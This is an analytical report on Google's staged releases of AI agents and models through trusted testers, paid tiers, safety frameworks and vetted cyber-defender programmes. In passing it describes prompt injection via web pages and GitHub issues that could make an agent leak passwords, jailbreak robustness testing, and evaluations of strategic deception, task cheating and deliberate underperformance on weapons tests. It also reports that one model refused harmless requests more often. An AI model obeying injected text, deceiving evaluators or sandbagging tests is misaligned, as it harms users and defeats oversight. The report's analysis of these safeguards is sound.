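Confirmation works only if the software recognises that an action is sensitive and the user reads the request. Someone who has approved 20 correct requests may approve the next one without looking. The active-tab limit made testers more likely to notice a mistake, but it also made the agent much less useful, because watching Mariner book a table could take longer than booking it themselves. Google had a commercial reason to drop this limit whatever the testers found.

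In May 2025, about five months after the first tests, Google opened Mariner to American subscribers of AI Ultra, a new plan that cost $249.99 a month. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, subscribers had to be at least 18 and could run up to 10 tasks at once. The tasks ran on virtual machines (simulated computers) in Google's data centres, which kept Mariner away from the files on a subscriber's own computer. Subscribers could watch, pause or cancel each task live, and Mariner could prompt them to take over when a site required a password or payment details.

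However, nobody can closely watch 10 tasks at once. If each task succeeded independently at the benchmark rate of 83.5%, the chance that all 10 would succeed was about 16%. The subscribers' version may have been more reliable than the one Google tested, and most failures would only have wasted time. Still, a subscriber running all 10 should have expected some tasks to go wrong while they were looking at others.

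Google warned subscribers that Mariner's safety features "may not always function as anticipated", and that it might not always ask for confirmation. It told them to supervise Mariner closely when they were logged in to sensitive sites or when a mistake could have serious consequences. Users were therefore still largely responsible for preventing harm, even though Google had removed the limit that made supervision easiest.

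Subscribers were in some ways paying to be testers. They could rate finished tasks and teach Mariner a task by recording their screen and explaining each step aloud. Google trained its models on their conversations unless they opted out, and on screen captures and other page content only if they opted in. But they were not trusted testers in the sense used here, because Google did not select them for their skills or background. The price kept their number down, as it had with Gemini Advanced, but it limited access by ability to pay rather than skill at supervising an agent.

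In the same month, Google gave trusted testers the Computer Use API, a separate tool that let developers build their own agents to operate browsers and other software. In *Building with AI*, Google promised to give more developers access later that year. Developers who build agents are more likely than most subscribers to know how to test them on dummy accounts and hostile web pages.

Mariner never became a standalone product, and Google still called it an early research prototype while subscribers were using it. *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (Roth, 2026) reported that it closed on 4 May 2026 and that its technology was still used in Gemini Agent and in AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reported that many features were also moving to the Gemini API, through which developers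 use Google's models.

Google has also built a browsing agent into Chrome. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to review the agent's plan and check whether the agent has understood the request. This review can catch a misunderstanding early, but it offers less protection against prompt injection, because the agent may read the malicious instruction only after the review.

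### Jules and its public beta

Google announced its coding agents the same day as Mariner. *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) described them as acting on a developer's behalf. Jules worked with GitHub, a service where developers store code and discuss changes. A developer gave it a problem, such as a known bug, and Jules drew up a plan and edited the code. At first only a select group of trusted testers could use it. Google planned to admit other developers in early 2025.

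Testers could change Jules's plan and had to accept its edits before these became part of their main project. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of the code, so developers can usually undo a bad change. Undoing a purchase or recalling an email is much harder. This difference may be why Google opened Jules to the public in the same month that it restricted Mariner to its most expensive subscription. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) announced on 20 May that the public beta had no waitlist and covered every country where Gemini was available.

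Prompt injection could affect Jules too. From June 2025, developers could start a task by adding a label to a GitHub issue (a bug report or request). Strangers can usually write issues on a public project, so their text could end up among the agent's instructions. A developer who reviewed the finished code would catch many attacks, but the review would come too late if Jules had already sent a password to an attacker.

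Google's *Changelog* (2025) records what the company changed in Jules during the public beta. In the first two weeks it shortened waits at busy times, repaired the connection with GitHub, cut failures by two-thirds and set a limit of 60 tasks a day. Later it made Jules less likely to get stuck.

The beta ended on 6 August, after 78 days. Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* reports that thousands of developers used Jules for tens of thousands of tasks and publicly shared more than 140,000 code improvements. Google said their feedback helped it fix hundreds of bugs. Some users were less happy, and InfoQ (2025) quoted one who was "generally not impressed" and complained about obvious faults in the interface.

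Google introduced paid plans when the beta ended. iPhone in Canada's *Google's Jules AI Coding Tool Now Available to Everyone* (2025) reported that free users got 15 tasks a day, a quarter of the limit Google had announced in May. The AI Pro plan offered five times as much capacity as the free plan, and AI Ultra offered 20 times as much. Korevec said Google had based the pricing on "real usage" over the previous few months, according to TechBriefly. She also said feedback had led Google to explain more clearly that it might train AI on code from public projects but not on private code.

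Two days after the beta ended, Google added a "critic" to Jules that checked each proposed change for subtle bugs, missed cases and inefficient code before Jules finished. The critic was meant to make the code more secure and reliable. Jules had no such check during the beta, so Google evidently did not consider it necessary for wider access.

Jules was the only one of the three prototypes to become a full product, but it was short-lived. Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026) reported on 30 October 2026 that Google was winding it down and moving its technology to Antigravity, a platform for building software with agents. In its statement, Google called the original Jules "an experiment to learn" how such agents could help developers work faster.

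ryanvale (2026), in *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手*, a post on a Taiwanese developers' forum, summarised Google's timetable. Users had until 11 November to finish their current work, after which they could only view and export it until the service ended on 31 December. Their code would remain on GitHub, but the agent's memory, schedules and set-up instructions would not, and another agent might be unable to import them. ryanvale also warned that exported settings could contain passwords or other credentials. People who rely on an experimental agent can thus face a good deal of work when the experiment ends, even if it never made a serious mistake.

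### Research groups and robotics firms as testers

Some of Google's trusted testers are organisations. In February 2025 Google invited research organisations to apply to test its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank scientific hypotheses, under a contract with its own clauses on data and results. In March it named Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools as testers of Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that helps robots reason about physical space. Such organisations can often check results that an individual could not. A laboratory can test a proposed hypothesis by experiment, and a robotics firm can try a new model on a machine behind a barrier, with an emergency stop. But these organisations are also possible customers, and well-known ones such as Boston Dynamics make a prototype look more credible. Google may choose them partly for these commercial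 reasons, and they may hesitate to criticise a company whose technology they hope to use.

### Safety measure, product research or publicity?

Google gave both product development and safety as reasons for the agent tests. Hassabis wrote that the company wanted to learn from how trusted testers used the prototypes so it could put the new capabilities into more products. He also listed work with trusted testers as part of an "exploratory and gradual" approach to safety and security questions about agents.

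The main reason to call the programmes safety measures is that they limited how many people a flaw could harm. If Mariner had a serious flaw in December 2024, it could harm only a small number of people, who knew they were using a prototype and had to watch it work. This limit protected people even if the testers never reported anything useful. Bystanders were less protected because they had no warning, but fewer cameras meant fewer people in view.

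The way Google widened access looks much more like product research than a safety process. If safety had also determined the timing, one would expect Google to relax the limits once the safeguards had proved reliable. But it allowed Mariner to run 10 tasks in the background while warning that the safeguards might fail. The improvements Google recorded during the Jules beta were mostly to speed, reliability and convenience, and it used data from the beta to set prices. The evidence is incomplete because the Jules changelog begins with the public beta and omits what the trusted testers found in the previous five months.

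Publicity is a weaker explanation for the programmes, though it may explain when Google announced them. A waitlist and a few testers let Google present Astra as something people were already using, long before it had glasses to sell. But a video could have drawn most of that attention, and Google had little need to keep Mariner running for almost 17 months, or to repair Jules week by week, unless it also wanted to learn how people used them.

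The Visual Interpreter can most reasonably be called a safety measure, because the professional overseer is there to protect the tester during the session. Google could strengthen this case by publishing how often overseers had to correct the prototype and how serious the errors were. For its browsing agents, it could publish how often users refused a request for confirmation and how many of the attacks that red-teamers hid in web pages succeeded.

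## Deep Think: reasoning modes held back for safety evaluation in 2025

Google announced Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, on 20 May 2025, the same day it opened Jules to the public. In this mode the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and revises or combines them before answering, a process that can take minutes.

More reasoning can make a model more dangerous for the same reason it makes it more useful. A long task fails if any essential step fails. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time will complete the task about 35% of the time. At 98% per step, that rises to about 82%. Making a weapon also takes many steps, so a model that catches more of its own mistakes could be more helpful to someone trying to make one, even if it has learned no new facts.

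Google delayed Deep Think twice in 2025 and cited safety both times. The public waited 73 days for the first version and 16 days for the second.

### The first delay

In its May announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was taking "extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and wanted "further input from safety experts". As part of this process, it would give Deep Think to trusted testers through the Gemini API before releasing it widely. Google did not say how many testers would take part. It also set no release date, unlike with Bard and Gemini Ultra, so it could wait for the results without breaking a promise.

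Google released Deep Think on 1 August to subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, who got a fixed number of prompts a day. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the release incorporated feedback from early trusted testers and was a significant improvement on the version announced in May. Staff had also worked to make it faster and more reliable. Google therefore used the 73 days between the announcement and the release for product development as well as safety tests, and did not say which took longer.

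It is unclear how many outsiders used the API in that time. In August, Google said it was still working to give trusted testers API access "in the coming weeks". The purpose was now to learn how useful Deep Think was to developers and businesses. When Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, it announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that selected researchers, engineers and companies could use the mode through the API "for the first time". The testers of mid-2025 may have been a very small group, or some may have had access other than through the API.

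Mathematicians got a stronger version of Deep Think than subscribers did. In July, an advanced form of Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would give a version of this model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, before releasing it to subscribers. On 1 August, Google said it was sharing the gold-medal model with a small group of mathematicians and academics. That model took hours to work through a hard problem. Subscribers got a faster variant that scored 60.7% on the same contest, enough for a bronze medal. Logan Kilpatrick of Google first announced that subscribers were getting the gold-medal model, then corrected himself in a post that Willison (2025) preserved.

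Mathematicians are good testers for the gold-medal version of Deep Think because they can find subtle gaps in proofs that most subscribers would miss. Google wanted to learn how the model could help their research. The model's slowness is enough to explain why subscribers did not get it. Google did not mention separate tests of this version in its published safety results.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

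The "frontier safety evaluations" were tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind had revised three times by April 2026.

The policy is based on critical capability levels, the points at which a model needs extra protections. To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The level that mattered most for Deep Think concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help someone with few resources use scientific methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

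Models can improve between one round of tests and the next, so Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. It works like a car's fuel warning light, which comes on before the tank is empty. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) describes what follows when a model reaches the threshold:

1. Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed.
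2. It draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from the level, the plan may only add further tests.
3. If the model needs more protection, Google can secure its weights against theft and add safeguards for users, such as safety training and monitoring.
4. If the model has reached a critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the protections have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. It reviews this before releasing the model.

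An alert does not require Google to delay a release if the company completes the necessary steps first. Google itself sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and approves its own safety cases.

When judging a safety case, Google may consider whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections. Its reasoning is that one more such model adds little risk. That reasoning holds for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

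### What the tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think found

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on the day of release, said the company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. The company could not rule this out, so it added protections as a precaution.

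The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, who used the model to work through attack scenarios. They then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time it would save. They judged that the model gave substantial help with some stages of an attack compared with searching the web. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which makes the overall risk hard to estimate, because the same proportional increase adds more risk when the initial chance of success is higher.

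Other tests supported the same conclusion. The model beat earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry. Its longer answers were often more detailed, and some were potentially usable, but they did not consistently guide a user through every difficult step. Google did not write its own open-ended questions on chemical weapons and relied on outside groups to include chemistry in their tests.

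Those groups found that the model planned better than its predecessors and sometimes gave specific, usable technical help. It also made errors that only an expert would notice, which limits the danger from novices.

Google DeepMind described the outside results on weapons and hacking as "interim", and the outside tests for deceptive behaviour were still under way. Google had delayed Deep Think partly to get more input from safety experts, yet released it before some of them had finished. Its own tests had already shown that the model needed more protection, so the missing results might not have changed the decision, but Google made it without knowing whether the unfinished tests would find problems its own had missed.

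Google added several protections:

- Filters and other measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers.
- Automated monitoring, with people, including weapons specialists, reviewing the conversations it flagged.
- Penalties for serious misuse, including disabling accounts.
- Red-teaming of the protections themselves.

The monitoring runs after a conversation, so it cannot stop the first dangerous answer. Google argued that making such a weapon would take a long time and many conversations, giving it more chances to notice. That argument is convincing for an attacker who needs help throughout, but less so for a trained scientist who lacks only one detail. The daily limit on prompts and the cost of opening several Ultra accounts probably helped too.

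Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the release. The protections may have made the model less useful to ordinary users, since it refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Hacking was a lesser concern. The model solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty exercises in one set but only three of the 13 hard ones. It met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro already had, but not the critical level.

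In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did not reach the critical level for weapons. The August precautions were still reasonable, because Google did not know this when it released the model.

### The second delay

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro and announced a Deep Think mode for it. Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that subscribers would get the mode "in the coming weeks", after "extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers". Google did not identify the safety testers or say how many there were. Doshi (2025) announced the mode's release to Ultra subscribers on 4 December in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*.

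This time Google probably did not use the wait to improve the model. On the day of release, 9to5Google (2025) listed scores on three difficult benchmarks that were identical to those Google had published in November. A shortage of computing power might still have contributed to the delay, but there are fewer alternatives to the safety explanation than there were in August.

Google published much less about what the extra tests found. Doshi, a senior director of product management, did not mention them in her short post. The first Deep Think had its own 20-page model card. For the second, Google added a few lines to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), stating that the safety results in Deep Think mode were "consistent with" those for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers therefore have to rely on the Gemini 3 Pro results.

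Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level. It met the alert threshold for hacking by solving 11 of 12 hard exercises, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but it could not complete any of 13 newer exercises that simulated whole attacks. Outside evaluators also found that it had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation.

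More surprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for weapons that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached, although it was better at some biology tasks. Google had changed the standard in September. The old critical level described what a model could help someone do, while the new one depends on whether that help would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The findings also differed between the two models. Google's expert red-teamers, like the outside testers, found that Gemini 3 Pro would help an attacker mainly by saving time.

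The new standard makes sense because someone can know how to make a weapon without being able to make one. But it is harder for outsiders to check, since Google itself calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain". Because the standard changed between the two models, the lower result does not show that Gemini 3 was safer.

Google did not announce a similar delay for the February 2026 upgrade, which subscribers got the day it was announced. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a blog post about Google's next model, complained that there were no safety results for the upgrade. It quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who warned that companies that disclosed nothing would escape the scrutiny that more open companies received. According to the post, Google maintained that the improvement did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run additional safety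 tests and would share them. The framework requires a new assessment only for meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and Google decides what qualifies.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model underlying Deep Think, very differently eight weeks before it announced the first Deep Think delay. Anyone could use the model free from 25 March 2025, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, but Google published no safety results that day. Google released more information later, as it changed the model's label.

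| Date in 2025 | Google's label | Safety information published |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | None |
| 16 April | Preview | A short model card |
| 28 April | Preview | A 17-page update with specific test results |
| Late June | General availability | A longer technical report |

On 3 April, Doshi defended the lack of a model card. According to TIME, she described the model as a limited, "experimental" release meant to help Google collect feedback and improve it. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for production. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

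Critics said Google had broken three voluntary pledges, made at a White House meeting in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In the White House pledge, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, covering their safety tests and limitations. In Seoul, it agreed to explain how outsiders, such as governments, were involved in assessing risks. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

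In August, 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint by backing an open letter from PauseAI UK. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timetable for safety reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

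A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. The company told TIME that the model's outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, as well as the UK institute, which received the model only after its release.

The critics have a stronger case about outside testers than about the late model card. The pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for publication, and even PauseAI accused Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before release. But Google had plainly promised to explain the role of outsiders. It did not answer when journalists asked in April about government testers, and it did not name its testers until August, five months after the release.

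### What separates a preview from a release

Google's labels mainly describe how finished a product is. "Experimental" or "preview" can usefully warn developers not to build a business on a model that may change next month, but neither label limits the harm the model can do. A person who wants help with an attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and a wrong medical answer from either can do the same harm.

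Who can use a model, and whether Google can keep track of them, matters more for safety than what Google calls the release. By that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was released in March 2025, while Deep Think was still in testing that summer because only selected people had access. The framework supports this view, since it requires a risk assessment before the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model and treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones. Google also called Gemini 3 Pro a preview, but its announcement referred readers to a model card, so a preview label need not delay the card's publication.

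A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) now explicitly allows Google to skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to "a small number of trusted testers". The responsible internal body must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level.

This rule is reasonable if the testers are few and Google knows them well, and it lets outsiders report problems earlier. But it means trusted testers may use a model before Google has fully assessed how dangerous it is. The footnote does not define "small" or specify how carefully Google must check the testers. A few dozen mathematicians might easily qualify under the rule, but 10,000 people recruited for their varied backgrounds, as for Bard, should not.

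## Gemini 4 and the Fairwind Program: vetted cyber defenders first in 2026

Google let mathematicians try Deep Think early to learn how the model could help their research. When it introduced the Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026, the first outside users were organisations that defend computer systems. Google still wanted feedback, but also wanted these organisations to fix flaws in their own software before attackers could use the same models to find them.

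Someone has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder read or change things they should not, before defenders can patch it or attackers can exploit it. A security engineer may also ask a model for code that exploits the flaw, to prove that it is real, and a criminal could send exactly the same request. A filter based only on the request has to allow both or refuse both, so Google decided to check who was asking. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar programmes.

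### How organisations get into the Fairwind Program

Google began with a pilot in July 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI Model for Cybersecurity* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reported that government agencies and trusted partners would get the model first to reduce the risk of misuse.

The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, wrote that early access would give defenders "a vital adaptation window". Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, said three groups would come first:

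- Governments and national cyber authorities.
- Operators of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare, telecommunications, energy and financial networks.
- Technology platforms whose software many other organisations rely on, so that one repair can protect millions of users.

Google DeepMind lists the rules on its *Fairwind Program* web page. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may use the models only for defence and academic research, including analysing malware, reverse engineering software, and simulating attacks with permission. Only a partner's own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may have access, and the partner must track their use. Employees must log in with a phishing-resistant method, and partners cannot share or resell access.

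These checks are much stricter than the "few details" Google requested from people who wanted to try Project Astra. But the background checks cover organisations, so Google depends on its partners to notice a dishonest employee, such as an engineer at a reputable bank.

Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and the page sends organisations that are not yet customers to a guide to getting started with it. The programme therefore also gives organisations a reason to buy from Google. A hospital group that uses a competitor's cloud may need help just as badly. Outside the programme, Flynn said, any Cloud customer could use Google's repair tool with publicly available models, and Google's charitable arm had given $36 million to 35 clinics that provide free security support to American hospitals, school districts and utilities.

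Flynn's launch post says the programme had "more than 650 participating partners globally". Four weeks later, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) gave the same figure, but said the programme had opened on 3 September and signed up the partners since then. Google's post is the better source, and it means that Google had recruited them before the launch. The number of partners using the specialised models is less clear, because the programme's web page says only that "a set of" partners get them.

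### What Flash Cyber and CodeMender do

Partners use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber through CodeMender, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in October 2025. The model does the reasoning, and CodeMender provides the software for working on an organisation's code. According to Techzine's *Google strengthens use of AI for cyber defense*, CodeMender analyses a vulnerability, identifies its cause and proposes a patch. Separate AI systems review the patch before human developers assess it. Flynn said defenders could now produce verified patches in minutes instead of weeks.

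SC Media reported that 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* described a test of the July model on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model found 55 confirmed flaws, against 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Google had not published how many of the model's reports were false alarms, how many of its patches developers accepted, or how often a patch broke something else, so the score does not show how much work the tool saves. If a team needs an hour to check each report and four out of five are false, it spends five hours checking for each real flaw before starting the repair.

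### Two releases, each with a 13-day restricted phase

| Date in 2026 | Model | New users |
|---|---|---|
| July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Government agencies and trusted partners, in a pilot |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind partners |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Paying developers, businesses and subscribers |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fairwind partners |
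| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Paying developers, businesses and AI Ultra subscribers |

Argon is a general model for coding, office work and cyber defence, so many more people were waiting for it than for Flash Cyber. Kavukcuoglu announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and wrote that releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach". AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google was withholding its most powerful model from the public for now. Google did not commit to a release date, and Schenck found no estimate more precise than "soon" in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

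Zorz (2026) reports Google's reasons in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Google was strengthening its safeguards against cyber-attacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and adjusting them with feedback from early testers. Red teams inside and outside the company had already tested the safeguards. Google also had monitoring systems that followed Argon's reasoning and actions and could stop it.

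Fairwind partners and Google's own teams got a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails, so they could not tell Google when a filter refused a harmless request. They could still show Google what legitimate security work looks like, which would help it decide what the public version should allow. Red teams were responsible for finding out whether an attacker could get past the filters.

An unrestricted model is also more dangerous if the wrong person gets access to it. If all 650 partners had Argon, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use it through a stolen account or a corrupt employee, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 48%. At 1 in 10,000 per partner, it would be about 6%, so strict login rules could greatly reduce the risk. The number of partners with Argon may have been well below 650, since *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026)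 described them as "a small group".

The best example of what defenders gained comes from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. Wiz has a programme that scans critical public infrastructure for serious weaknesses and fixes them for free. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, and that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information. Zorz noted that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Withholding the name is sensible while the flaw is open, but saying whether it had been fixed would not have helped an attacker.

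### What Google tested before the wider release

On 13 October Kavukcuoglu published a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), announcing access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of the company's safety work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers independent external tests on weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. It also assesses whether Argon cheats on tasks or goes beyond what a user asked for, and whether it could recognise a weapons test and deliberately do badly, which would make the test worthless.

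Google tested the safeguards separately from the model's abilities, in two ways. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards catch the kinds of request they are meant to catch. Robustness tests check whether someone can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its rules, and how serious the result would be. For example, a filter that blocks every plain request for attack code but misses the same request presented as fiction could do well on coverage and badly on robustness.

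Much of this work must have started before 30 September, because outside groups need weeks to test a model, as they did with Gemini Ultra. The restricted phase probably gave Google time to adjust the safeguards and finish its checks, rather than to assess the model from the beginning. The report's date suggests the first defenders were using Argon before Google published its assessment.

Google treated Gemini 4 Carbon in much the same way. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it Google's strongest model. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, and that access was limited to vetted defenders. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google had added safeguards, and *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity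 Benchmarks* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that Google was still testing them.

Google released Carbon more widely on 10 November, to AI Ultra subscribers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reported that the subscription now started at $100 a month in the United States and that Carbon had daily usage limits in Search. Carbon uses more tokens to explore a problem and check its own work, and Google still recommended Argon for most coding and office tasks.

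Both restricted phases began on a Wednesday and ended on a Tuesday, 13 days later. If Google had been waiting for a result, such as the safeguards passing a test or a certain share of flaws being repaired, the phases would probably have differed in length. This suggests that Google decided beforehand that each phase would last about two weeks, and would have changed the end date only for a serious problem. However, two releases are not much evidence, and neither shows what Google would have done if it had found a serious problem.

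### Governments as testers and as users

Google also said in September that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. The process probably involves the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which signed a testing agreement with Google DeepMind in May 2026. Google had been less open in 2025, when Fortune asked about government testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

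Unlike private testers, officials may know from secret work which methods hostile states are using, which would let them judge whether a model's help would make a real difference. They also have less commercial reason than a cloud customer to soften their criticism of the product.

Early access does not guarantee that officials finish testing a model before its public release. According to OpenAI, early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 helped the same American centre's experts understand how the system was built, but they attacked it only after its release. Officials may have finished testing Argon before 13 October, or they may have been testing a product that was already on sale. Because the process is voluntary, Google could presumably have released the model either way.

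Governments are among the defenders that the Fairwind Program puts first, but some also break into other countries' computer systems, and a model without cyber guardrails would help them do it. The program's rules forbid this, but each partner keeps track of its own employees, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to let an American company inspect its records. Google could reduce this risk by giving access to agencies that protect hospitals and public services and refusing it to those that also carry out attacks. That rule would be hard to apply in countries where one agency does both.

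### The employees who found Argon weak

On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees doubted how good it was (summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现*, 2026). People with direct knowledge of the work said Argon did well on standard benchmarks but less well when employees used it in their jobs, and struggled with some programming tasks. Some staff thought Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models were improving faster than Gemini.

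Other employees disagreed. Some thought the new version had caught up with the leading laboratories. One familiar with the model's development said this was the general view inside Google, and denied that Argon did badly on messy, real-world programming work.

Google told Bloomberg that the criticism was inaccurate. Schoon (2026) also reported Google's defence in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*. Doshi told Mills that many employees were relying on Argon "for their hardest coding and research problems".

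Both sides may be describing their own experience accurately, since thousands of Google employees were using Argon on very different tasks. A benchmark task usually has a clear goal and an automatic check, while a request at work may depend on unwritten habits. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is good evidence that Argon was strong at programming, but it doesn't settle whether engineers with other kinds of work were right to prefer a competitor. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many employees shared their view.

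The doubts followed the delay of an earlier model. In May Pichai had said that Google's next major model would come in June, and most observers expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. In July Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the model was months late while Google worked on its abilities, particularly in coding. Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro y aumenta la inquietud* (2026), a Spanish version of Bloomberg's story, added that Google's launches are often delayed because each involves many departments, as its models go into Search, Maps, YouTube and other products. Mills also cited poor morale at Google DeepMind. Google eventually dropped the plan to release Gemini 3.5 Pro.

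Weak coding ability could plausibly explain why the other model never appeared, but it does not explain well why Argon went to defenders first for 13 days. Google could not have retrained a model of that size much in so little time. It also published Argon's price and benchmark scores on the first day, so it had evidently decided to sell the model more or less as it was.

Publicity fits the timing better. By announcing Argon on 30 September, Google could claim a lead over its competitors almost two weeks before most customers could check. Riley cited VentureBeat's count, in which Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts. This motive is compatible with the safety reasons. Google could have given defenders the model quietly and announced it on 13 October, but hundreds of organisations would probably not have kept the secret.

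### Can defenders do enough in 13 days?

Each phase contained about nine working days. A model that finds flaws and writes patches in minutes can achieve a great deal in that time if those are the slowest parts of the repair. If testing and installing the patches takes longer, the model mostly creates a backlog of patches waiting for those steps.

If Argon finds 100 serious flaws in a company's systems on the first day, and the company's engineers can test and install five patches a day, they will have fixed 45 by the time the model goes on general sale. The company is much safer if those were the 45 worst, but an attacker needs only one of the other 55. In July, according to ThaiCERT, Google said it built its cyber model partly because AI agents can find vulnerabilities faster than administrators can fix them.

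At Google, too, writing code is only part of the work. Its Argon agents were rewriting more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of the Fuchsia operating system, in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Zorz reported that such rewrites still had to go through audits, tests and reviews before Google could use them. Patching one flaw is a far smaller job, so the delay would be shorter. But even Google, which has more engineers and computers than almost any Fairwind partner, does not install an agent's work straight away.

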